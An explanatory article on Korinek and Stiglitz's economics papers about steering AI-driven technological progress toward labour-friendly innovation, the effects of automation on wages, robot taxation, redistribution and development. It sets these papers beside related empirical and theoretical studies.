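# Korinek and Stiglitz on steering AI progress and on development in poorer countries

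## What did Korinek and Stiglitz write about AI after 2019, and what did they build on?

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz are economists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) changes wages and the distribution of income. Since 2019 they have published two papers on this with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they warned that AI could reverse the gains poorer countries have made from world trade, because it may devalue the labor and natural resources they export. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), they asked how a society can guide innovation toward better-paid work, and what the limits of that approach are. Steering here means deliberately influencing which technologies people develop or adopt, through taxes, subsidies, research funding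 or persuasion.

Stiglitz, a professor at Columbia University, won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2001. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), which helped pay for the research, he made his name with work on markets in which one side knows more than the other (asymmetric information) and is a former chief economist of the World Bank. Korinek was at Johns Hopkins University when the two began publishing on AI and had moved to the University of Virginia by 2020.

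Both papers are NBER working papers, which economists circulate for comment without peer review or review by the NBER's board of directors. Economists normally revise working papers, and Korinek and Stiglitz revised *Steering Technological Progress* a lot between their full draft of April 2020 and the NBER version six years later.

### The 2017 paper

Korinek and Stiglitz's work after 2019 built on their earlier paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, in which they argued that the main economic challenge from AI would be the distribution of income. The paper came out in December 2017 as NBER working paper 24174 and later as a chapter in the NBER volume *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*.

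Better technology gets more output from the same people, machines and land, so it could make some people better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. That happens only if the winners compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz thought economists had been content to show that compensation was possible without saying how to bring it about.

Their most unusual argument is that a transfer from winners to workers supplies what a missing insurance market would have supplied. If people could insure against technological change before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, each new machine would trigger a payout from inventors to compensate workers for lower wages. Nobody sells such policies, because it is hard to write a contract about something that nobody has invented yet, and by the time AI was definite enough to insure against, the premium would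 already have been high. On this view, people who oppose the transfer in the name of free markets have misunderstood what a complete set of markets would do. Readers who think hypothetical contracts bind nobody will resist this argument, but the rest of the paper does not depend on it.

The ways compensation can fail matter more for the later work. If moving money from innovators to workers wastes enough output, workers may end up worse off than before the innovation, whatever the government tries. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that this was the usual case but could not rule it out. When markets work badly, an innovation can even hurt everyone. Their example is farming before the Great Depression. Better methods lowered crop prices, farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and city workers then lost their rural customers. They offered this as one interpretation of the Depression, and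 it is contestable.

Two passages in the 2017 paper anticipated Korinek and Stiglitz's later work. In one, they remarked that steering technology might serve as a second-best substitute where outright redistribution is infeasible. *Steering Technological Progress* grew out of that remark. In the other, they compared new technology to the opening of trade, and added in a footnote that trade shifts income between countries in ways that only cross-country transfers can undo. The development paper deals with losses that cross borders.

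### Labor-saving, labor-using, capital-biased

Whether workers need compensating at all depends on the kind of innovation. A labor-saving innovation lowers the demand for labor at existing wages, and so lowers wages, while a labor-using innovation raises both. The terms go back to the British economist John Hicks, writing in 1932. In the development paper, Korinek and Stiglitz give the simplest test, which is whether employers want more or less labor than before if the wage stays the same.

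A technology that is "labor-saving" in the everyday sense can still increase demand for labor. In their April draft on steering, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) treat a navigation app as good for labor demand. It spares drivers effort, but it also lets people with little knowledge of local streets take driving jobs. They contrast it with the self-driving car, which may mostly replace drivers.

In *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) define capital-biased progress as technical change that shrinks labor's share of total income. Wages can still rise if total income grows enough, so an innovation can be both capital-biased and labor-using. Korinek writes in INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, a plain-language article, that capital-biased innovations usually raised wages in the past but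 that many current ones do not. Part of his evidence is that real output per person in the United States has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median real wage has grown by barely 10 percent. By his own definitions, that gap shows capital bias, because workers fell behind, but it does not show that technology pushed wages down. The research he cites on industrial robots, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, supports his claim about current innovations better, since it found lasting losses of both jobs and wages in manufacturing communities.

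Sorting real technologies into these categories is harder than defining them, and Korinek and Stiglitz changed their view of one example between drafts. In April 2020 they listed ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft as labor-using and said that the platforms raise overall demand for labor. By August 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argued instead that the platforms let each driver deliver more rides in the same hours, which amounts to an increase in the supply of driving. If demand for rides does not grow enough to absorb that increase, drivers' pay falls, and they wrote that this seems to have happened.

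The term "labor-augmenting" is easy to misread because Korinek and Stiglitz changed its meaning. In 2017 they used it as the opposite of labor-saving. In the steering drafts it describes technology that makes each hour of work count for more. Such technology can lower wages, as in the ride-hailing case.

### A larger total and a transfer

Take an economy that produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of capital 40. An innovation raises output to 110 with the same workers and the same capital. What happens to wages? The steering drafts contain a small result, the same in August 2020 and August 2021, that splits the answer in two. Each group's change in income equals its old income times the growth rate of output, plus or minus a transfer, and the transfers add up to zero across groups. In symbols, for the return *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> on each input:

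Δ*F*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> · (Δ*F*/*F*) + Δ*F̄*<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here *F* is total output, the first term on the right is the input's proportional share in growth, and the barred term is the transfer.

With growth of 10 percent, the proportional part gives workers 6 and owners 4. The rest depends on the innovation:

| | Workers | Owners | Transfer from workers to owners | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
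| Before | 60 | 40 | – | 60% |
| Neutral innovation | 66 | 44 | 0 | 60% |
| Capital-biased but labor-using | 63 | 47 | 3 | 57% |
| Capital-biased and labor-saving | 55 | 55 | 11 | 50% |

The numbers in the bottom row illustrate the 2017 argument. Workers get 55, when they would have had 66 if everyone had shared the growth in proportion. The other 11 goes to the owners, who get 55 instead of 44. Overall, workers lose 5 and owners gain 15, so any payment from owners to workers of more than 5 and less than 15 leaves both better off than before.

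The break-even transfer in this economy is 6. If the innovation had raised output by only 2 percent, the break-even transfer would have been 1.2, and a much smaller shift toward capital would have been enough to cut wages. Workers are therefore most at risk from a technology that replaces them while adding little to output.

The split is an accounting identity that holds for any innovation in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output. Because it holds for all such innovations, it cannot be used to predict which row a given technology belongs in. It is useful for separating the part of an innovation that a planner concerned about wages would want from the part the planner would try to avoid.

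### Gains that nobody worked for

Why should the owners' extra income be easy to tax? The 2017 paper has a simple model of it. Output is *Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is capital, *H* is human labor and *M* is machine labor that does exactly what humans do. Adding a little machine labor lowers the wage bill and raises the return to capital by the same amount:

(*H* + *M*)*F*<sub>LL</sub> + *K F*<sub>KL</sub> = 0

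The first term is the fall in the earnings of both kinds of labor as the wage drops, and the second is the rise in the earnings of capital.

Suppose 100 workers and a stock of capital produce 10,000 a year, with half going to the workers, who earn 50 each, and half to the owners of the capital. The production function is Cobb-Douglas, which means each input keeps a fixed share of output. If someone adds one machine worker, output rises by about 50, and the machine's owner collects about 50. But the same capital is now spread over 101 workers, which makes it scarcer relative to labor, so the wage falls to about 49.75. The 100 human workers together lose roughly 25, and the owners of the old capital, who had nothing to do with the invention, gain roughly 25.

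In economics, a rent is income beyond what is needed to get something supplied. Korinek and Stiglitz call windfalls like this one quasi-rents. Workers as well as capitalists can receive them. In the paper with Martin Schindler, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Korinek and his colleagues give the example of skilled workers whose pay rises because an innovation happens to increase demand for their skills.

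A tax does economic damage when people change what they do to avoid it. When an innovation brings unexpected gains to the owners of existing capital, the government can tax those gains without reducing the amount of capital that already exists. The owners end up no worse off than before the innovation. The argument is stronger for land, since nobody can make less of it in response to a tax. Land also matters more over time. Korinek and Stiglitz reason that once machines can reproduce labor, whatever remains scarce will limit growth, and its owners will receive the gains.

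The authors caution that the government has to distinguish old capital, which has received a windfall, from new capital, which a tax would discourage. The gain must also be unexpected. Someone who buys equipment today because they expect AI to make it profitable has had no windfall, and taxing that return would deter the purchase. The longer people have seen AI coming, the smaller the share of its gains, other than gains on land, that a government can tax without discouraging investment.

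Innovators' own profits are a separate matter because they reward effort and risk, but Korinek and Stiglitz thought there was still a lot of room to tax them. They wrote that if the government had told Bill Gates in advance that it would take half of his returns above $10 billion, it would hardly have changed what he did.

### The later papers and their versions

Both later papers address the problem that governments cannot always collect quasi-rents at low cost and pass them to the losers. The development paper starts with the case where no government can do this, because the winners live in one country and the losers in another. INET issued it as working paper 146 on February 4, 2021, and the NBER issued it as working paper 28453 the same month. The IMF paper, written with Schindler, followed in June 2021. It extends a chapter for an Oxford University Press book on inclusive growth, and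 Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz note that parts of it use ideas from the development paper. They also cover rich countries, with charts of wages against productivity in Germany, France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and discuss domestic policy in more detail.

The earliest trace of *Steering Technological Progress* is a set of slides from March 2020, which Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) prepared for a conference of INET and the IMF on the macroeconomics of AI. A full draft followed in April. Korinek and Stiglitz revised it in August 2020 for the NBER's conference *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, held online on September 24 and 25, with their session scheduled for the second day. In the August 2021 draft, two passages on economies with many goods still ended in the note "to be completed". INET lists a version from May 2025, and Korinek and Stiglitz released the paper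 as NBER working paper 34994 in March 2026.

In the April 2020 abstract, Korinek and Stiglitz wanted better-paying jobs "especially for middle-class workers", and assumed that an economy should offer well-paying jobs to all able-bodied people, either because work gives people meaning or because large transfers are politically hard to sustain. The August 2020 abstract included neither point, though the assumption stayed in the introduction. The August 2020 and August 2021 abstracts are nearly identical. Both give intelligent assistants as an example of labor-friendly innovation and list ways to encourage more such innovations, from nudging entrepreneurs to subsidizing research.

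The 2026 abstract omits the assistants and the list, and includes robot taxation among the applications. Korinek and Stiglitz now weigh the limits of steering as well as its uses. They find that steering is worth more where social safety nets are less efficient. Its value rises at first as technology devalues labor, then falls beyond a critical threshold, where redistribution takes over. Some of this was in place by May 2025, when INET summarized the paper as a dual approach, with steering for the short term and new institutions for the long term. Korinek goes further in his INET article, writing that it would become optimal to phase out work gradually as its market value declines, a position far from the 2020 premise.

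In 2020 and 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz expected the focus of steering to shift from pay toward the meaning and satisfaction of jobs as workers grew richer. In 2026 they still expect a shift, but now toward human well-being in general, because they expect labor to be worth less.

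## Why might the market choose the wrong kind of AI?

A firm choosing a technology compares costs at today's wages. It has no reason to consider what wages will be once every other firm has made the same choice. Korinek and Stiglitz built their model of steering around this omission. They set it out at length in the August 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress*, and the abstract of the 2026 version describes a similar framework, with task automation still among its applications.

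### The market's choice and the planner's

In their 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz model an economy that produces a single good. Each person *i* owns a fixed amount of inputs, ℓ<sup>i</sup>, such as hours of work or capital, rents them to firms and spends the income. Firms choose their technology, described by *A*, and use inputs ℓ to produce *F*(ℓ; *A*).

A competitive firm takes wages and rents as given, so it earns the most by using the technology that produces the most output from the available inputs. Economists call this production efficiency. It means that a small change in technology would add nothing to output (*F*<sub>A</sub> = 0). The outcome is Pareto efficient, since no other technology could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. It is also best for society if a government can redistribute income at no cost, because the government could then maximize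 output and share it out as it liked.

Now suppose the government cannot move income at all. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a constrained planner, who can choose the technology but has to let people live on what their inputs earn. The planner gives each person a welfare weight θ<sup>i</sup>, which says how much that person's well-being counts, and picks the technology at which

Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sup>i</sup> · *u*′(*c*<sup>i</sup>) · (*F*<sub>ℓA</sub> · ℓ<sup>i</sup>) = 0

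The last bracket is the change in person *i*'s earnings when the technology changes slightly. Marginal utility, *u*′(*c*<sup>i</sup>), is the value to that person of a little more income, and it is higher for the poor. The planner multiplies each person's gain or loss by their welfare weight and marginal utility, and stops where the total is zero. The market settles where the unweighted sum, which equals the change in output, is zero.

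A tax τ on the technology brings firms to the planner's choice:

τ = −*F*<sub>ℓA</sub> · Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ<sup>i</sup> · [θ<sup>i</sup>*u*′(*c*<sup>i</sup>)/λ̄ − 1]

Here λ̄ is the average social value of a little extra income across people. A technology is taxed if it mainly raises the earnings of people whose extra income has a below-average social value, and subsidized if it mainly raises the earnings of people whose extra income has an above-average one. The revenue goes back to whoever paid it, so the tax itself redistributes no money and works only by changing which technology is profitable.

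This formula corrects the one Korinek and Stiglitz print in both their draft and their January 2022 slides. Theirs compares each person's marginal utility with a weighted average, and it holds (up to a constant) only when all the welfare weights are equal. In the automation example below, their formula would give a subsidy where the planner needs a tax. The error does not affect the planner's condition, from which the corrected formula follows.

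In this baseline model, whether the market's choice of technology is suboptimal depends on the welfare weights, which set how much each person's well-being counts. The market's choice is always optimal under some set of weights. If utility is logarithmic, so that a 1 percent raise is worth the same to rich and poor, those weights are proportional to people's incomes. Anyone who objects to the market's choice on these grounds therefore thinks that people's well-being should not be weighted in proportion to their income.

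### How much to automate

Korinek and Stiglitz's task model makes the trade-off concrete. Production consists of many tasks. Capital performs a fraction *A* of them and workers perform the rest, with output

*F* = (*K*/*A*)<sup>A</sup> · (*L*/(1−*A*))<sup>1−A</sup>

In a competitive market, capitalists receive the fraction *A* of output. Output is largest when the share of tasks automated equals capital's share of the inputs.

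The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the draft. Capital is 40 percent of inputs, utility is logarithmic, and the welfare weights are 0.2 for capitalists and 0.8 for workers. With logarithmic utility, counting every person equally gives these weights if one person in five is a capitalist. The last row shows a planner who favors capitalists.

| | Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Capitalists' income |
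|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 40% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Planner, capitalists' weight 0.2 | 29.6% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Planner, capitalists' weight 0.6 | about 50% | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The planner who favors workers raises their income by about 15 percent and lowers output by about 2.3 percent. The loss is small because the market's level of automation maximizes output, so cutting automation by the first percentage point barely lowers output, while moving 0.01 of income from capitalists to workers. Each further cut lowers output more. At 29.6 percent automation, automating one more percentage point of tasks would lower workers' income by 0.0066 and raise capitalists' income by 0.0111. The planner values a unit of income about 1.7 times as much when it goes to workers, so the two effects cancel and the planner stops there. A tax of about 0.45 per unit of *A*, or 0.0045 per percentage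 point of tasks, gets firms to stop at the same level.

If transfers were free, the same planner would leave automation at 40 percent and give workers 0.80. But the planner who favors capitalists thinks the market automates too little. In the model, whether automation is excessive therefore depends also on whom the planner favors and what transfers cost, not just on the technology.

Korinek and Stiglitz point out, following Acemoglu and Restrepo, that inventing new tasks for people also lowers *A*, so there can be less automation without restricting the use of machines. They are wary of relying on this, because many inventions may change production in ways that a list of tasks does not capture.

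In their 2022 slides, Korinek and Stiglitz place the choice at an earlier stage, research, where scientists can work either on making the whole economy more efficient or on automation. Moving scientists to automation lowers unskilled workers' wages only if machines can replace those workers easily enough. The threshold depends on how much general efficiency raises output. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises output by 0.4 percent, wages fall only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled labor, which measures how easily one replaces the other, is above 2.5. Below that, automation research raises unskilled wages too.

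### AI assistants need not raise wages

The draft's other main application is about which input's productivity to raise. Here, a technology that makes workers more productive can lower their pay, though most people would guess the opposite.

Take one unit of labor and one of capital, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Inputs with an elasticity below one are gross complements, and Korinek and Stiglitz consider this the more plausible case for labor and capital. Again the numbers are only an illustration:

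| | Output | Wage | Return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Labor's productivity doubles | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Capital's productivity doubles | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Doubling labor's productivity is like doubling the number of workers without adding machines. Labor becomes plentiful and capital scarce, so the gains go to capital. Doubling capital's productivity does the reverse. A planner who wanted higher wages would therefore favor better machines over more productive workers.

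The draft by Korinek and Stiglitz goes too far in saying that an elasticity below one means lower returns to labor when labor becomes more productive. In their production function, an elasticity below one guarantees only that labor's share of income falls. For a small improvement to cut the wage itself, the elasticity has to be lower than capital's share of income. In the example, both start at 0.5, and doubling labor's productivity raises capital's share above that, so the wage falls. If labor started with 60 percent of income instead, the doubling would raise output by 43 percent and the wage by 2 percent. The model also holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, a higher return to capital would draw in more investment, and more capital per worker raises wages.

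The 2021 abstract uses intelligent assistants as its example of labor-friendly AI, and Korinek's INET article still does. But the body of the draft classes them as labor-augmenting, which under Korinek and Stiglitz's preferred assumption is the wrong kind of progress for wages. They may still be right that particular assistants are labor-friendly. A headset that guides an untrained worker through a factory job may lower pay for trained workers while opening the job to people who earn less, and a planner would give that gain more weight. An assistant can also be modeled as a better machine. The draft gives the example of doctors who both diagnose and advise: if the two tasks complement each other, automating diagnosis and making it more efficient may raise what doctors earn from advice. The predicted effect on wages can therefore depend on whether an assistant is modeled as better labor or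 better capital.

Ride-hailing shows how easily an innovation can be misclassified as labor-using. Korinek and Stiglitz first put the platforms in that category, but by 2021 they wrote that drivers' pay seemed to have fallen. They offer no data for the later view, but it fits a criterion that Korinek set out in *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* while he still held the earlier one. He wrote that labor gains more from an innovation when demand for the product rises strongly as its price falls. If each driver can deliver more rides, drivers therefore need passengers to want many more of them. In the 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz add that the platforms devalued taxi drivers' skills, and they warn that AI assistants could similarly devalue workers' skills by making them dependent on instructions.

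### Failures that do not come from distribution alone

In the baseline model, the market at least produces as much as it can, but this no longer holds when there is market power. Korinek and Stiglitz give an example in which firms decide how specialized to make their jobs. Specialization raises productivity, but it also makes workers hard to replace. A worker who is the only person able to do a task can hold out for more pay. That bargaining power weakens if a second person can do the task and disappears if anyone can. Firms therefore stop specializing when the next gain in productivity is worth less than the resulting rise in pay. They de-skill jobs and accept lower productivity in return for cheaper labor. The draft's examples of de-skilling are the conveyor belt and standardized procedures in fast food.

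A planner who cares enough about workers would choose more specialized work. One who cares less might not, because workers with bargaining power hold back some of their labor to keep their pay up, and that is also a loss. So the result still depends on the weight the planner gives to workers, but here firms' wish to keep pay down also distorts the private choice.

Employers can also have power over wages, which economists call monopsony. In the draft, when a firm does a large share of the hiring for some kind of work, taking on more people pushes up the wage for everyone it employs, so it hires fewer people. If it accounts for half of the hiring and wages must rise by 0.5 percent to attract 1 percent more workers, it will pay only 80 percent of what the last worker adds to output. Korinek and Stiglitz say that such firms choose technologies that extend this power, but they do not prove it.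 In that section's equations, firms still choose the technology that maximizes output. Their examples, non-compete clauses and training that is of little use at other firms, are plausible, although a non-compete clause is a contract and not a technology.

The draft briefly mentions two other distortions. Managers may automate more than is profitable because machines are easier to manage than people. Governments tax labor more heavily than any other input, which gives firms a reason to use less of it even where a worker would do the job at lower cost to society.

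Innovation has market failures of its own. In their 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz already distinguished the surplus that goes to innovators from the changes in wages and returns that innovations cause. An innovator with a monopoly charges more than it costs to supply the invention, so too few people use it. Knowledge also spills over to rivals who pay nothing for it, so the inventor collects only part of the benefit. Researchers then follow private profit, which can differ from the social return even if we ignore distribution. In their development paper, they conclude that the market generally gets both the rate and the direction of progress wrong.

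Spillovers alone could lead to too little automation as easily as too much. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that other forces may push in one direction, toward too little investment in AI that extends workers' judgment and creates new tasks. These forces are misaligned incentives among firms and developers, path dependence (earlier choices shape what is worth building next) and a widespread belief in automation.

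### Employment and pay in exposed jobs

Everyone in the baseline model works a fixed amount, so a fall in the demand for labor can reduce only pay. But in American payroll records, employment has changed while base pay has hardly changed.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, a shortfall that was 15 percent in July 2025. Firms are hiring fewer young people for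 these jobs, not letting more of them go. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

The most useful result for the steering argument comes from Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, who used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish automating use, where the user hands over a task, from complementary use, where the user works on it with the model. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of the youngest workers grew by about 10 percentage points less. Complementary use was associated with no such slowdown, and with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. The team used to call complementary use "augmentative" but dropped the word because labor-augmenting progress means something else in growth theory, as the wage example above illustrates.

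Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, so it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. That comparison may remove some of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, but they had fallen back to their earlier position by late 2022 and kept falling. I am most concerned that the payroll figures differ from national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could not be distinguished from zero.

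The payroll figures may therefore overstate what has happened nationwide. They also cover only base pay, not the bonuses and shares that matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Danish data allow a more direct test because they identify who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, and linked the answers to official earnings and hours records. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction, and they found no effect even among daily users. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at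 others. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives reported entirely new tasks, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. In the task model, this kind of change lowers *A*.

The Danish data end in December 2024, a year and a half before the American data, and AI systems improved a great deal in between. The Danish study's comparison of adopters with non-adopters would also miss the kind of wage loss Korinek and Stiglitz describe. In their model, competing firms all pay the same wage, so a technology that lowers it does so for workers at every firm, whether or not their employer has adopted it.

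## When is steering better than redistributing income, and can it be done?

Unlike the planner in the 2021 model, real governments can move money between people, but they lose some of it because taxes discourage work and investment and agencies cost money to run. Voters may also refuse to pay for redistribution. A government worried about wages can therefore either influence which technologies firms use or leave technology alone and tax those who gain from it. The choice depends on two findings of the 2026 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz: steering is worth more when the safety net is inefficient, and its value rises as technology devalues labor, then falls past a threshold.

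The automation example from the previous section shows how both results can arise. The figures use the 2021 model, but Korinek and Stiglitz did not derive them. With the same inputs and welfare weights as before and no transfers, the planner who favors workers cuts automation from 40 to 29.6 percent of tasks. The planner values being able to do this as much as a 4.5 percent rise in everyone's income.

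Now suppose the government can tax capitalists, and 80 cents of each dollar reaches workers. The planner then cuts automation only to 35 percent, because cutting it further would bring workers less than 80 cents for each dollar it cost capitalists, and a transfer would do better. Steering is worth only about half a percent of income in this case, and it would be worth nothing if the whole dollar reached workers. If less than about 60 cents reached them, the planner would not use transfers at all.

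To see the rise and fall, keep the 80 cents and let capital's share of inputs grow:

| Capital's share of inputs | Tasks the planner automates | Taken from capitalists (market output = 1) | Value of steering, as a rise in everyone's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 0.02 | 0.46% |
| 40% | 35% | 0.12 | 0.55% |
| 60% | 55% | 0.32 | 0.62% |
| 90% | 88% | 0.67 | 0.28% |

In this example, steering is worth most when capital is a little over half of inputs. In the bottom row, workers end up with 0.66 but earn only 0.12 of it. The rest comes from the transfer, so protecting a few more tasks for them hardly matters.

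The gains in the table are small, so anyone who thinks that taxes and benefits work fairly well should expect little from steering, even in a model built to show its advantages. The case for steering is much stronger where politics blocks redistribution, the situation Korinek and Stiglitz had in mind when they wrote in 2021 that large transfers might be hard to sustain. Neither their abstract nor Korinek's INET article gives a figure for the threshold, so a government could not use the result to tell which side of the threshold its country is on.

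### Taxing robots and AI

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes the steering paper's result on robots. When a firm buys a robot, demand for labor falls, which slightly lowers what workers earn elsewhere. Economists call an effect that works through prices a pecuniary externality, and they usually ignore it because what one person loses, another gains. Korinek and Stiglitz call it a *social* pecuniary externality when its effect on distribution matters and redistribution is costly. In that case, a robot tax makes firms take the effect into account and gives them a reason to shift spending from better robots to technology that makes workers productive. Such technology raises pay only under some conditions, as the wage example in the previous section showed, so the benefit of a robot tax depends partly on what firms develop instead.

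*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms that automate too much. In this model, a tax on profits does not reduce automation, so the tax has to fall on the machines. Suppose a firm would make 100 with workers and 110 with machines. After a 30 percent profit tax, it would keep 70 or 77, so it would still choose machines. A levy of 15 on the machines would reduce the 110 to 95, so it would choose workers. A basic income also fails, because it does not change the firm's comparison. In Korinek and Stiglitz's framework, however, a basic income gives the planner less reason to steer, because the poor have more money.

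Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, reach the opposite conclusion about robots. They calibrate a model to the American economy, make automation more productive, and look for the tax rates that give the highest welfare in the long run. They find that the best rate is zero for both robots and capital income, because taxing either discourages investment, and the lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. The 2021 steering model leaves out this cost because it holds the amount of capital fixed. But Nakatani and Miyamoto take the improvement in automation as given, so their robot tax cannot redirect invention. Their government can also send money directly to displaced workers, which, by Korinek and Stiglitz's own result, reduces the need for steering.

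A government may have reason to tax a technology even when society is better off with it. Costinot and Werning (2019) study a government that can tax the firms a new technology affects and can tax wages progressively. They find that technological progress is always welcome, even with these limited tools, and derive formulas for how much to tax new technologies. This is more optimistic than Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), who could not rule out innovations that leave workers worse off whatever the government tries.

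Whether AI should be taxed also depends on whose wages it lowers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers. In their model, the government has to leave cognitive workers well enough off that they don't prefer to pass as manual workers. AI makes passing less attractive by narrowing the pay gap, so as long as that is the constraint, the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax traditional capital.

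The policy reverses when AI has pushed cognitive pay down far enough. Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. But in their equations, it comes when manual workers are tempted to pass as cognitive workers, which suggests that manual workers have become the better-paid group and that the government is taxing them to help cognitive workers. A basic income changes neither result. The finding fits Korinek and Stiglitz's view that the income of the affected workers matters, since a planner has less reason to protect high earners from a technology that reduces inequality.

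Korinek and Lockwood ask how to raise revenue as wages shrink. They explicitly leave steering out of their analysis and list it among the measures for the period before AI displaces most labor. After that, they would rely on taxing consumption and avoid taxing robots used in production, which would discourage investment. They would tax robots only later, when AI systems use much of what the economy produces and a tax on human consumption no longer reaches it. Between this paper and the steering paper, robot taxes have two uses, an early one to change what firms invent and a late one to raise revenue.

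### The non-monetary value of work

Jobs also give people identity, status and company, and people care how much control they have over their working day. In the 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz therefore add a term to each worker's utility for what the job is like apart from its pay:

*U*<sup>i</sup> = *u*(*c*<sup>i</sup>) + *v*(*A*) · ℓ<sup>i</sup>

*v*(*A*) is the satisfaction or dissatisfaction a worker gets from each hour of work under technology *A*. Firms in the model ignore it because everyone supplies a fixed amount of work whatever the job is like. A firm that makes its jobs worse therefore loses no workers and doesn't have to raise wages. The planner weighs job quality against pay, and gives up some output for better jobs.

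A basic income moves this balance toward job quality. For a worker with logarithmic utility who earns $30,000, a technology that makes the job more satisfying but cuts pay by $600 reduces income by 2 percent. If the improvement in the job is worth 1.5 percent of income, the planner rejects the technology. With a basic income of $30,000 on top of the wage, the same $600 is 1 percent of income, and the planner accepts it. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz expected steering to shift toward the quality of work as people grew richer.

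The claim that firms ignore job quality is much weaker when workers can choose between jobs. Employers then have to pay more to attract people to unpleasant or dangerous work, and can pay less if they make the work more pleasant, so they have a reason to consider job quality when they choose technology. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in passing that their result depends on fixed labor supply, but they do not work out how much of it would hold without that assumption. Some of it probably would, because employers face little pressure to improve jobs where workers have few alternatives, as under monopsony, and people who badly need money will accept bad conditions for slightly higher pay.

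Well-being in the 2026 abstract covers more than job quality. For example, Korinek and Lockwood write that when labor has lost most of its value, innovation could still be steered toward making the goods people consume cheaper.

### The instruments

Korinek and Stiglitz's proposals differ in how much policymakers must know about a technology before acting. Cutting taxes on labor requires the least knowledge, because it would weaken the incentive to replace workers in every industry without requiring officials to decide which inventions are good. But the government would have to replace the lost revenue, and a consumption tax would bring back part of the burden on work, because wages buy less when prices include the tax. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax of 25 percent is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Replacing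 labor taxes with a consumption tax therefore helps labor only to the extent that existing wealth bears the cost.

Another proposal is guidance for developers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that AI companies already try to avoid bias and discrimination, even at some cost to profits, but often treat effects on jobs as an afterthought. Guidance is inexpensive, and the people building a system may understand its uses better than anyone else. But it relies on goodwill, and if one company gives up a profitable way of replacing workers, a competitor may sell it instead.

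Unions and works councils, which are elected to represent a company's employees, could have a say in which technologies the company adopts. They know the workplace and have an interest in resisting technology whose main purpose is to make workers replaceable. But they answer to people who already have jobs there. Trained factory workers might well oppose a headset that lets untrained people do their work, even if a planner concerned with the poorest would want it.

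Governments also pay for a large part of AI research. Korinek suggests in his INET article that they could require applicants for public money to assess how their work would affect different groups of workers. Finally, a government could tax or subsidize particular technologies directly, which is the instrument closest to the model and requires the most knowledge.

### Can anyone know enough to steer?

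*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy research organization, makes the fullest case against steering. It addresses steering in general and does not discuss Korinek and Stiglitz's paper. It argues against proposals to discourage "so-so" technologies, which displace workers without raising productivity enough to create demand for labor elsewhere. Self-checkout machines are the usual example.

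To identify such a technology in advance, officials would have to know whether workers will use it as a tool or be replaced by it, and how much more productive it will make firms. They would also have to predict its effect on jobs at suppliers and customers, since a firm that automates may expand and buy more from others. The hardest thing to predict would be which later inventions it will make possible. Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, was still looking for uses for it years later.

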